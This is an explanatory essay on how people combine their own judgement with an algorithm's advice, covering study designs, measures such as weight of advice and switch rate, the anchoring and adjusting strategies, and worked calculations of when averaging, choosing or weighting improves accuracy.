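# How people say they use an algorithm's advice, and how they actually use it

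## Taking advice from an algorithm: the task, the measures and the terms

An algorithmic advisor is a model that shows its prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the final decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the tasks studied in more than 100 papers, including medical diagnosis, loan applications, bail and university admissions. The person can use or ignore the advice, so the quality of the decision depends partly on how they combine it with their own judgement. People can describe how they do this, and researchers can also infer it from their decisions, but the two may not match.

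In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway, along with the price that a simple statistical model predicted.

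A participant could treat the model's price in several ways. Someone who follows the model gives its price as their own answer. Someone who anchors on it starts from the model's price and moves away based on their own information, for example by lowering the price because the subway is far. Someone who adjusts starts from their own price and moves it part of the way to the model's. Someone who consults the model only when unsure prices the easy apartments alone and uses the model for the others. Someone who ignores the model prices every apartment as if there were no model.

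Some of these strategies can produce the same number. Suppose the model predicts $1,000,000 and a participant answers $850,000. The participant may have started at the model's price and come down by $150,000, or started at $800,000 and gone up by $50,000. Whether a researcher can tell which happened depends on the study's design.

### Judgement-first and advice-first designs

In a judgement-first design, people answer on their own, then see the advice, then answer again. In an advice-first design, they see the advice from the start and answer once.

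The judgement-first design comes from research on advice between people. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it as the "judge-advisor system", in which one person, the judge, makes a judgement after hearing from an advisor, who is typically absent and unknown to them. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) report in *Advice from artificial intelligence* that most research on human advice has used this set-up. Researchers later put a model in the advisor's place, in a wave of studies that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates to around 2020. In a recent example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again.

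This design is useful because it records the person's answer before they see the advice, so researchers can see any change afterwards in each case. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have this first answer, because they can then compare the actual decisions with the best ones possible from combining the person's information with the model's.

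In an advice-first study, each participant gives only one answer, so nobody can observe a change of mind, and the two routes to 850,000 dollars look identical. Researchers can still detect influence by comparing groups. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 252 participants price the apartments without a model. The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who saw the model's price gave higher estimates for that apartment than participants who had no model. The advice had evidently raised their estimates, though researchers cannot tell from this comparison which individuals it influenced or by how much.

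*Beyond AI advice* (2026) turns the same idea into a rate. For each case, the researchers take the share of the unaided group who disagreed with the AI, which is the most that the advice could change. They then divide the difference in disagreement between the unaided and advised groups by that share. If 60% of unaided people disagree with the AI and only 45% of advised people do, the rate is 15 out of a possible 60 points, or a quarter. When everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the researchers enter a zero. This choice is debatable because it treats a case in which nobody could have changed their mind as one in which people rejected the advice, making the average lower than if the case had been dropped. The rate describes a group, so it cannot be compared with one person's account of what they did.

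Studies seem to have moved towards asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice. In 2021 Lai and colleagues described showing the advice first as typical, and listed seven papers in which people predicted first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a multi-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed and a single-step one in four (some studies used both). This comparison probably overstates the shift, because Raees and Papangelis only included studies with objective measures of whether people relied on advice appropriately, and several of those measures require a first answer.

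One drawback of asking for a first answer is that the answer may not be independent of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues piloted a version in which participants priced an apartment, saw the model's price, revised their own, and went on to the next apartment. Those who saw a simple model with its workings displayed began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the model's rule from earlier apartments. The researchers therefore collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning the model, so that none of its influence would be counted as the participants' own judgement.

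The other drawback of answering first is that it may change how people use the advice. In the first two apartment experiments, both advice-first, participants who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment than participants who could not. In the third experiment, which was judgement-first, this difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing the apartments alone made people more likely to notice the odd layout. They also point out that these participants had their own earlier price on the screen, whereas those in the first two experiments had their guess at the model's price. Because the comparison is between separate experiments, it is only suggestive. Although the judgement-first design makes adjusting easy to measure, it leaves little room for anchoring, because a person who has just committed to a price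 can hardly start from the model's.

### Agreement rate, switch rate and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and researchers can compute it in either design. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the advisor's answer, so it requires a first answer from the person.

A high agreement rate alone does not show that the advice had any effect. Suppose two doctors each read 100 scans with a model's help and end up agreeing with it on 85.

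| | Agreed before seeing the advice | Disagreed at first | Switched to the advice | Final agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 | 20 | 5 | 85% | 25% |
| Doctor B | 50 | 50 | 35 | 85% | 70% |

The model changed five of Doctor A's readings and 35 of Doctor B's, but the two doctors would look the same in an advice-first study. A doctor and a model can also agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% even if the doctor never sees the model's answers.

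For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

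If a participant first estimates a price of $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $850,000, the weight of advice is 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved, on average, 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI's help had a mean weight of advice of about 0.54.

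The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left out such cases, so their averages cover only the apartments where a person's first estimate differed from the model's. This is sensible, but it means that weight of advice cannot show whether the model made someone more confident in their first estimate.

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are another problem, because they can be calculated but not read as a "share". If the participant above had responded to the model's 1,000,000 by dropping from 800,000 to 700,000, the weight of advice would be −0.5, a move away from the advice. A final answer of 1,100,000 would give 1.5, an overshoot. Such values arise easily when the first estimate is close to the advice, since even a small revision is then large relative to the gap. The version of the formula that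 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used takes absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which turns −0.5 into 0.5. A participant who moved away from the model's price by half the gap would then get the same score as one who moved halfway toward it.

The switch rate is the weight of advice applied to yes-or-no decisions. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, and the first answer differs from the advice, the weight of advice is 1 when the person switches and 0 when they stay. Its average over those cases is the switch rate. When the first answer matches the advice, the weight is undefined, and the switch rate also leaves those cases out.

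In both versions, an average can hide different strategies. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, repeat this warning from Soll and Larrick, two researchers on human advice. Someone who keeps their own estimate 70% of the time and adopts the advice in full the other 30% has a mean weight of advice of 0.3, and so does someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time. Researchers need the individual decisions to tell these strategies apart.

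### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude to the advisor, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Love and colleagues quote Lee and See's widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the effect of the advice on the decision and has to be measured from behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, between being willing to make oneself vulnerable to another party and acting on that party's advice.

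Baines and colleagues conclude that people rely more on an advisor's advice when they trust the advisor more, whether it is a person or an AI. According to Lai and colleagues, reliance also depends on workload, time pressure, the effort of checking the advice, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability. For example, a radiologist with a long queue of scans may accept a reading from a model she thinks is mediocre, while one who is confident in her own ability may overrule a model she rates highly.

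In the first apartment experiment, participants shown a two-feature model with visible workings were more confident in it than those shown an eight-feature model with hidden workings, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But both groups' own price estimates were equally far from the model's. This is only weak evidence that attitude and behaviour differ, because the difference in confidence was no longer significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices.

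The literature does not always distinguish trust from reliance in its terms. Love and colleagues call a shift towards the advice "trust behaviour", and some of the studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed treat accepting a model's suggestions as an objective measure of trust. Both measure reliance, since they record what people did.

Appropriate reliance means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis stress that neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate can show which of these is happening, because neither takes account of whether the advice was correct. In the apartment example, participants with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than participants without one, because they were drawn towards the model's price. The same pull made them less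 accurate than participants without a model on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model overpriced.

### How researchers collect reports of strategy

A reported strategy is a person's own account of how they combined their judgement with the advice. A participant might write that she took the model's price and lowered it for apartments far from the subway. This is a claim about reliance rather than trust, and it can include details missing from a record of final prices, such as which price she started from and why she changed it.

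Researchers collect such accounts in several ways, most of which appear in the survey by Lai and colleagues. The easiest is an open question after the task, often a "why" following a rating. An exit interview lets the researcher ask what an unclear answer meant. Both usually ask someone to sum up many decisions at once, so a participant who followed the model on ten apartments and overruled it on two may report only that they followed it. Thinking aloud, in which people voice their thoughts while they work, ties the account to a particular case. With all three methods, researchers typically sort the statements into themes afterwards, and the resulting list of strategies depends partly on how they sort them.

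Rating scales are easier to analyse, but they record only how much a participant relied on the model, not how she used it. Someone who averages her own estimate with the model's for every apartment and someone who copies the model for half of them could both reasonably tick the middle of the scale.

Most studies still rely on ratings. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected some subjective measure, most often confidence or a form of trust, and only two combined quantitative and qualitative methods. Lai and colleagues found that many papers did not publish their survey questions, so readers may be unable to check whether participants were rating the model or describing how they used it.

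## The five strategies stated as decision rules

A strategy for using advice works like a formula that takes a person's own estimate $x$, the advice $a$ and the person's confidence $c$, and gives their answer $y$. For example, someone's own estimate might be $x = 100$ and the model's advice $a = 140$.

| Strategy | Rule | Answer when $x$ = 100 and $a$ = 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | $y = x$ | 100 |
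| Following | $y = a$ | 140 |
| Adjusting | $y = x + w(a - x)$, with $w$ between 0 and 1 | 120 if $w$ = 0.5 |
| Anchoring | $y = a + d$, where $d$ is a correction based on the person's own information | 130 if $d$ = −10 |
| Consulting only when unsure | $y = x$ if $c$ reaches some threshold, otherwise use $a$ | 100 if confident, 140 if unsure and willing to follow |

The $w$ in the rule for adjusting is the weight of advice, so ignoring and following are its two extremes.

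The rule for anchoring doesn't include $x$, so a person can use it without working out what they would have answered alone.

The rule of consulting the algorithm only when unsure is incomplete, because it does not specify what the person then does with the advice. They might follow it and answer 140, or move halfway towards it and answer 120. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a version for clinicians who read scans for cancer. The clinician reads each scan alone and keeps her reading if she is confident. Otherwise she calls up the AI and considers its recommendation and explanation before deciding, but "considers" could cover several rules.

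Psychologists who study advice between people often use shorter lists. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, names three policies: ignoring the other opinion, moving some way towards it, and adopting it completely. Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, lists nearly the same three as rejection, adoption and combining. A researcher can tell which of these a person used from the first estimate, the advice and the final answer, but cannot tell where the person started, which distinguishes anchoring, or how sure they were, which matters for the strategy of consulting only when unsure.

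### Different rules that give the same answers

An answer of 130, like the apartment price of 850,000 dollars, could come from either starting point. The person could start from the advice of 140 and subtract 10, or start from their own estimate of 100 and move three quarters of the way to 140. If someone who starts from the advice also has their own estimate in mind, these can be the same calculation, since moving a quarter of the way back from the advice (140 − 0.25 × 40) gives the same number as moving three quarters of the way towards it (100 + 0.75 × 40).

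A researcher could try to tell the two apart by changing the advice. If the model's number for the same case were 160, someone who always subtracts 10 would answer 150, and someone who moves three quarters of the way from 100 to the model's number would answer 145. But someone who starts at 160 and moves a quarter of the way back towards 100 would also answer 145. To distinguish between the two people who would answer 145, the researcher needs evidence about the process, such as what each person looked at first or what they said as they worked.

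People's starting point seems to affect their final answers. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who formed a judgement before receiving advice with people who received the advice first, where the advice was the median of other people's estimates. Over five studies, the advice-first participants gave fewer answers close to the advice. They were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to search for further cues. So although the two formulas can produce the same number, people who start from the advice seem to look for reasons to move away from it.

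Individual answers distinguish a person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice from one who follows it in 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest, though both have a mean weight of 0.3. If their own estimate is 100 and the advice is 140, the first always answers 112, while the second answers either 140 or 100. Averaging over people causes the same problem, because three followers and seven ignorers also have a mean weight of 0.3. *Mix and Match*, a framework for modelling decisions made with AI help, addresses this by treating the population as a mixture of types of decision-maker, each with its own process.

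In Yaniv's first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate for each, and answered again. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, but 58% of the 450 individual answers had a weight of 0.3 or less, 20% were near the middle, and 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more. This spread can't be explained by some students always following the advice and the rest always ignoring it, because each student's mean would then be 1 or 0, and the middle half of the students had means between 0.19 and 0.47. Many students must have treated some questions differently from others, or moved part of the way toward the advice. Because an average can hide this variation, Schweickart, drawing on earlier work by Soll and Larrick, calls the usual shift of about 30% an averaging artefact.

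Even with the separate answers, researchers cannot distinguish someone who consults the model only when unsure from someone who follows it on three cases out of ten for no particular reason, unless they also collect a confidence rating for each case before the advice appears. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports such ratings for a task with discrete answers. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels and 35.9% at the highest. The rate would have been flat if people had followed the AI at random, and would have dropped suddenly to zero if they had all shared a strict threshold. The pattern fits a looser rule in which people are less likely to take the advice when they are more confident, but the analysis was exploratory, so it should carry limited weight.

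### "Anchoring" as a starting point and as a bias

A participant who writes that she anchored on the model's price means that she started from it, but psychologists usually use the word for an error. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974. They rigged a wheel to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what it was. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations, so it was a mistake to let it influence the estimate.

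Collins thinks "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for being influenced by a model's prediction, because the prediction usually carries information. He criticizes work by Rastogi and colleagues, who varied how long people had to overrule an AI and treated agreement with its wrong answers as a sign of anchoring bias. The participants had been led to believe the AI was right 85% of the time. Someone who believes this should lean towards the AI, and will then do worse on the cases it gets wrong and better on the cases it gets right. Collins found both effects in the results. To avoid doing worse on any cases, people would have had to disregard the AI on exactly the cases it got wrong.

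This criticism of the label seems right, but the participants may still have been partly at fault. In one experiment, they could see three facts about each case that the AI lacked, so they had some way to spot its errors. Anyone who failed to use those facts would have stayed too close to the advice.

The same difficulty arises in *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's prediction. The prediction influenced the later estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did, and the researchers took this to confirm anchoring bias. But they also write that giving 50% weight to independent, well-intentioned advice would generally be rational. By that standard the experts were close to the ideal, and their accuracy improved overall. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.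 This looks more like a bias, but a hurried expert's own estimate is probably worse, so relying more on the AI could still be sensible.

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports a cleaner test. In four experiments, the researchers told participants that the advice was useless. Participants moved towards it anyway, even after the researchers controlled for intentional use of the advice. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. If so, people may also move towards good advice partly without intending to, and they might leave this out when they describe their strategy.

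People can also stay too close to bad advice when they have no reason to think it worthless. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Rader and colleagues in which 1,232 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Some received extreme advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw this advice before the photograph stayed close to it and lost accuracy. When the advice was sensible, participants who saw it first moved too far from it. Both groups still did better than people without advice.

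Schweickart points out that researchers who study advice call it a bias to move too little towards a number, while those who study anchoring call it a bias to move towards it at all. He attributes the difference to the number's credibility, which is lowest for a random anchor, higher for ordinary advice and highest when people learn the true value. In the running example, if 140 came from spinning a wheel, the right answer is 100, and 120 shows a bias. If 140 came from a model that is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors, 120 is a good answer and 100 is a mistake.

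Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring, even when the effect is real. The traditional account is that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from anchors. An answer close to the advice therefore does not show that the person started from it. And a person who says they started from the advice is not admitting to a bias, because starting there is harmless if they then adjust by the right amount.

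### Two senses of "adjusting"

"Adjusting" causes a different confusion, because many forecasting studies use the word to mean changing the algorithm's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, from nine facts about each student. Most had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Of those not allowed to change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those allowed to adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those allowed to overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

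Under the rules above, the people who took the model's forecast and changed it were anchoring. To forecasters, an adjustment is the change from the model's forecast, but here it means the change from the person's own estimate. If the model forecasts 140 and the person's own estimate is 100, an answer of 130 is an adjustment of 10 in the forecasting sense and 30 in the sense used here. A large adjustment therefore means little reliance on the model in the first sense and heavy reliance in the second.

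Limits on adjustment can also lead people with different intentions to give the same answer. Under a cap of 10, someone who wanted to answer 100 could go no lower than 130, which is also the answer of someone who thought 130 was right. Most people did not seem to be constrained by the limits. Those who chose the model and could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved 4.71 percentiles away on average, and only 39% of those allowed ten changes used them all. People who could use the forecasts however they liked ended up 8.18 percentiles away. None of these figures is a weight of advice, because the people who used the model gave no estimate before seeing its forecast.

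Collins reanalysed the data and found that the capped adjustments left accuracy about the same as the model's alone, while the unlimited changes to ten forecasts reduced it. He concludes that people more often move too far from a model (too little anchoring) than stay too close to it, though one forecasting task cannot show how common this problem is.

People can also anchor on their own first estimate. In a strategy Schweickart describes, they start from that estimate and move towards the advice until the number seems reasonable. By the definitions used here, they are adjusting. A participant who writes "I anchored and then adjusted" could therefore mean either strategy, so a researcher has to find out which number they started from.

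### Yes-or-no decisions

The rules for anchoring and adjusting work only when there are numbers between the person's estimate and the advice. A radiologist who answers "no cancer" and then sees a model's "cancer" can only keep her answer or switch. Corentin Boidot, a researcher at the École Navale in France, notes that researchers first used the judge-advisor design for numerical estimates and now apply it to classification, but few have modelled how advice affects those decisions.

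The radiologist's confidence can still move part of the way toward the model's answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of cancer and, for simplicity, answers "yes" whenever the chance is above 50%. If the model's "yes" raises her estimate to 45%, she still answers "no", but with less confidence, whereas if it raises her estimate to 60%, she switches. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) draws a similar distinction for numerical estimates, between revising a single best guess and revising the probabilities around it. A person can revise the probabilities without changing the best guess, so a study that records only answers would count the radiologist at 45% as having ignored the model.

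A radiologist who anchors starts with the model's answer as her default and overrules it only if she sees a clear reason to. One who consults the model only when unsure uses its answer as a tie-break in cases she finds too close to call.

With some illustrative thresholds, one can work out when each rule leads her to reject a "yes" from the model.

| Rule | She rejects the model's "yes" when her own estimate of the chance of cancer is |
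|---|---|
| Following | never low enough |
| Anchoring: accept unless the evidence is clearly against it | below 20% |
| Adjusting: add 30 points, then answer "yes" above 50% | below 20% |
| Consulting only when unsure: let the model decide between 40% and 60% | below 40% |
| Ignoring | below 50% |

Each rule sets how sure she must be of "no" before she overrules a "yes". With these numbers, anchoring and adjusting produce exactly the same answers. Collins makes a related point about the time experiment, where adjustment was visible only as disagreement with the AI. Disagreement could not show whether people were moving away from an anchor or deferring by default, which he calls "two distinct processes".

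Confidence ratings taken before and after the advice would distinguish some of these rules. An adjuster's confidence should change even when her answer stays the same, while the confidence of someone who uses the model only to break ties should not change on cases she found easy. Ratings cannot reliably identify anchoring, because a person who starts from the model's answer may have no earlier opinion to rate. To identify it, a researcher would have to see the order in which she worked.

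Sorting the answers by correctness does not reveal the strategy either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes cases where the person first disagreed with the AI and one of them was right, and sorts them into four outcomes by whether the person's first answer was right and whether they kept it. Strict followers, who always abandon their answer, and strict ignorers, who always keep it, can each produce only two of these outcomes. Anyone who sometimes switches can produce all four, whatever rule they use.

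### Checking again and accepting only part of the advice

Suppose the person who estimated 100 is surprised by the model's 140 and checks the case again. She finds a bathroom she had overlooked and answers 135. Her weight of advice is 35/40, or about 0.88, which looks like heavy reliance. Yet she may have given the model's number no weight as evidence and changed her estimate only because of the bathroom. If she had found nothing new and stayed at 100, she would have appeared to ignore the advice. If she had found that the apartment was smaller than she thought and answered 90, her weight of advice would have been −0.25, as if she had reacted against the advice.

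Checking again needs its own category because all five rules leave the person's own estimate unchanged. When people check again, they replace $x$ with a new estimate, $x'$, which they may then give as their answer or combine with the advice.

Yaniv's third study offers slight evidence that people do something like this. A computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to a participant's first estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. A person who always moved the same share of the way towards the advice would have given both halves the same weight. But the more knowledgeable participants gave more weight to advice in the right direction (0.33, 0.33 and 0.27 at near, middle and far distances) than to advice in the wrong direction (0.29, 0.23 and 0.18). Yaniv suggests that people retrieved more support from memory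 for the helpful advice. They may have thought about the question again, but they may also have favoured the helpful advice without doing so, because they suspected from the start that their first estimate was too early or too late.

Records of how long people spent on a case and which information they reopened would be better evidence. People also may not always think checking is worth the effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes earlier work that treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of verifying an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. On this view, the same person might check a short case and follow the model on a long one.

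Some clinicians accept one part of a recommendation and reject another, which is less of a problem for the list. Suppose a model recommends a drug at 140 milligrams, and a doctor prescribes it at the 100 milligrams she already had in mind. She followed the model on the drug and ignored it on the dose, so the existing categories work if the researcher records each part separately. Recording the whole decision as "accepted" or "overruled" would misdescribe it.

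This solution works less well when the parts of the advice depend on each other. A doctor who rejects the recommended drug, for example, cannot sensibly follow the recommended dose, because the right dose of one drug may be dangerous for another. People can also accept the model's reasoning and reject its number. Yaniv notes that verbal advice does not allow the kind of weighting he measured, since there is no distance from a first estimate to a reason. If someone re-examines the case because of the model's reasoning, the closest description is checking again.

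The list also lacks strategies that depend on something other than the person's own confidence. Lehner and Yeo describe a pattern in which the clinician follows the AI whenever it is confident and otherwise ignores it and works alone. In one of their simulations, the AI was confident enough to be followed in about 65% of cases. The size of the disagreement can matter too. In Yaniv's second study, more knowledgeable participants gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near their own estimate, but only 0.17 when it was far away.

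Adding a category for every such condition would make the list endless. It is simpler to separate what people do with the advice from when they do it. Ignoring, following, adjusting, anchoring and checking again are things people do, while consulting only when unsure is a condition that can apply to most of them. Someone might follow the model when its confidence is high, check again when its answer differs from hers by more than 30, and otherwise keep her own answer. If she had to pick one of the five strategies on a questionnaire, any choice would leave out most of what she does.

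## When each strategy makes decisions more accurate

Whether it is most accurate to follow a model, ignore it or choose an answer in between depends on how large the person's errors are, how large the model's are, and how often both err in the same direction. For numerical estimates, these facts are enough to calculate each strategy's average error.

### Weighting two estimates

Call the person's error $e_x$ and the model's error $e_a$, and assume that neither is biased, so that over many cases each one's errors average to zero. Let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviations (SDs) of the errors, which measure their typical size. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if the person and the model nearly always go wrong together. Someone who gives the advice a weight of $w$ ends up with an error of $(1-w)e_x + we_a$. Squaring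 this and averaging over many cases gives the expected squared error:

$$E(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_x^2 + w^2\sigma_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_x\sigma_a$$

Ignoring the advice ($w = 0$) leaves $\sigma_x^2$, and following it ($w = 1$) leaves $\sigma_a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_x^2 - \rho\sigma_x\sigma_a}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\sigma_x\sigma_a}$$

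Suppose the model's errors have an SD of 10 and a correlation of 0.2 with the person's.

| Expected squared error | Own error SD 20 | Own error SD 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 400 | 144 |
| Averaging ($w$ = 0.5) | 145 | 73 |
| Following | 100 | 100 |
| Best weight | 91 ($w$ = 0.86) | 71 ($w$ = 0.61) |

The model is more accurate than the person in both columns, but following the model is more accurate than averaging only in the first. Averaging helps because errors can cancel. If the person's estimate is 100, the model's is 140 and the truth is 125, their errors are 25 and 15, while the average of 120 is off by only 5. If the truth is 150, both estimates are too low, and the average is off by 30, the mean of their errors, 50 and 10. The average's error is never larger than the mean of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers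 call "bracketing". *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* notes that bracketing is more likely when errors are independent.

For the person with an SD of 20, this cancelling doesn't make up for giving half the weight to a much worse estimate. Averaging beats following only when $\sigma_x^2 + 2\rho\sigma_x\sigma_a < 3\sigma_a^2$, which in this example means the SD of the person's own errors is below about 15.4.

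A higher correlation can also reverse the ranking. If the errors of the person with an SD of 12 correlated at 0.8 with the model's, averaging would give 109 and following would again be better. This could happen if she priced apartments from the same listing as the model. Someone who had visited the apartments would probably make different errors.

When the errors of the two estimates are correlated enough, the less accurate estimate adds nothing. In the first column, a correlation of 0.5 would make the best weight 1. A person whose errors have an SD of 10 should ignore a model whose errors have an SD of 20 if the correlation is 0.5 or more. In general, ignoring the model is the best of these strategies when $\rho$ is at least $\sigma_x/\sigma_a$.

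No weighting can remove a bias that the person and the model share. If both price apartments 10% too high on average, any weighted average of their estimates will also be 10% too high on average. As Yaniv et al. (2012) explain, averaging reduces random error, so the result should be close to the truth only if the bias is small.

The formula doesn't directly cover anchoring, because someone who starts from the model's number may have no estimate of her own. Her correction helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the model's error. If the model says 140 and the truth is 130, subtracting 5 or 15 halves the error, but subtracting 30 doubles it. Corrections unrelated to the model's errors reduce accuracy on average. If the model's errors have an SD of 10 and the corrections have an SD of 5, the expected squared error rises from 100 to 125. So anchoring helps when a person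 knows something specific that the model doesn't, and small corrections are safer than large ones. This fits Collins's reanalysis of the maths-test forecasts, in which only the unlimited corrections did harm.

### Choosing one estimate or averaging both

People rarely know the error sizes well enough to calculate the best weight. In 2009, Soll and Larrick used their PAR model to compare two rules that need less information, averaging the estimates and choosing whichever seems more accurate. Choosing means sometimes ignoring the advice and sometimes following it. They limited the model to these two rules partly because people in their experiments mostly used one or the other.

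*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes the three quantities in the model: how much the person and the advisor differ in accuracy, how likely the person is to detect which is better, and how much their information overlaps. The two cases above show how these interact. When the person's own error SD is 20, always picking the better source gives an expected squared error of 100, compared with 145 for averaging. But wrongly picking herself gives 400, so choosing is more accurate than averaging only if she picks the model more than 85% of the time. When her own error SD is 12, even perfect choosing gives 100, so averaging is always more accurate. If the correlation in that case rose to 0.8, choosing would be more accurate, provided that she picked correctly at least about 80% of the time.

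The PAR model uses average absolute error, so its exact thresholds differ, but the pattern is similar. Its main conclusion is that people should usually average unless one source is much more accurate and they can easily tell which. A shared bias strengthens the case for choosing one source. Soll and Larrick developed the model for advice between people, who are often about equally good at a task. An algorithm with a published record could be far more accurate than its user, and the user could know it, so exceptions to averaging may be more common with algorithmic advice.

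Bednarik and Schultze add the option of weighting the two estimates by their perceived accuracy. They assume unbiased and independent errors, so the best weight on the advice is $\sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_a^2)$. If the person's squared error is three times the advisor's, the advice should get 75% of the weight. They conclude that a person should never completely ignore either estimate, but this depends on the errors being independent. In the case discussed earlier, a correlation of 0.5 was enough to make one estimate useless.

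Someone who knows the error sizes can't do worse by weighting than by averaging or choosing. But suppose she overrates herself and thinks the ratio of the model's squared error to her own is three times what it really is. She then uses the wrong ratio in Bednarik and Schultze's formula. With the correlation still at 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Expected squared error when the person overrates herself threefold | Own error SD 20 | Own error SD 12 |
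|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 100 (she picks the model) | 144 (she picks herself) |
| Averaging | 145 | 73 |
| Weighting | 126 ($w$ = 0.57) | 87 ($w$ = 0.32) |

Weighting comes second in both columns, while choosing is best in one and worst in the other. Choosing is risky because a slightly larger misjudgement can change which source a person picks. If the person with an SD of 20 overrated herself fivefold, she would choose her own estimate and her expected squared error would rise to 400. With weighting it would rise to only about 163, because she would still give the model's estimate some weight. Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting beats averaging over a sizeable range of accuracy differences and misjudgements, and beats choosing over a larger one. Averaging is better when the difference in accuracy is small or hard to detect.

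People could also switch between averaging the two estimates and choosing one. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that, if the errors are independent, people should average unless one source's squared error seems to be at least three times the other's, in which case they should choose the better source. This works well if they judge the ratio correctly. But if a person is exactly as accurate as the model and believes its squared error is four times hers, she will keep her own estimate every time, even though averaging would have halved her squared error.

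### Consulting the model only when unsure

When the answer has to be yes or no, a person can't average her answer with the advisor's, so any gain has to come from knowing when to switch. Suppose she is sure about 60% of cases and gets 90% of them right, and is unsure about the other 40% and gets 55% of them right. Alone, she is right on 54% + 22% = 76% of all cases. Suppose the advisor is right on 75% of both kinds of case, slightly worse than she is overall. If she keeps her answer when sure and follows the advisor when unsure, she is right on 54% + 30% = 84% of all cases.

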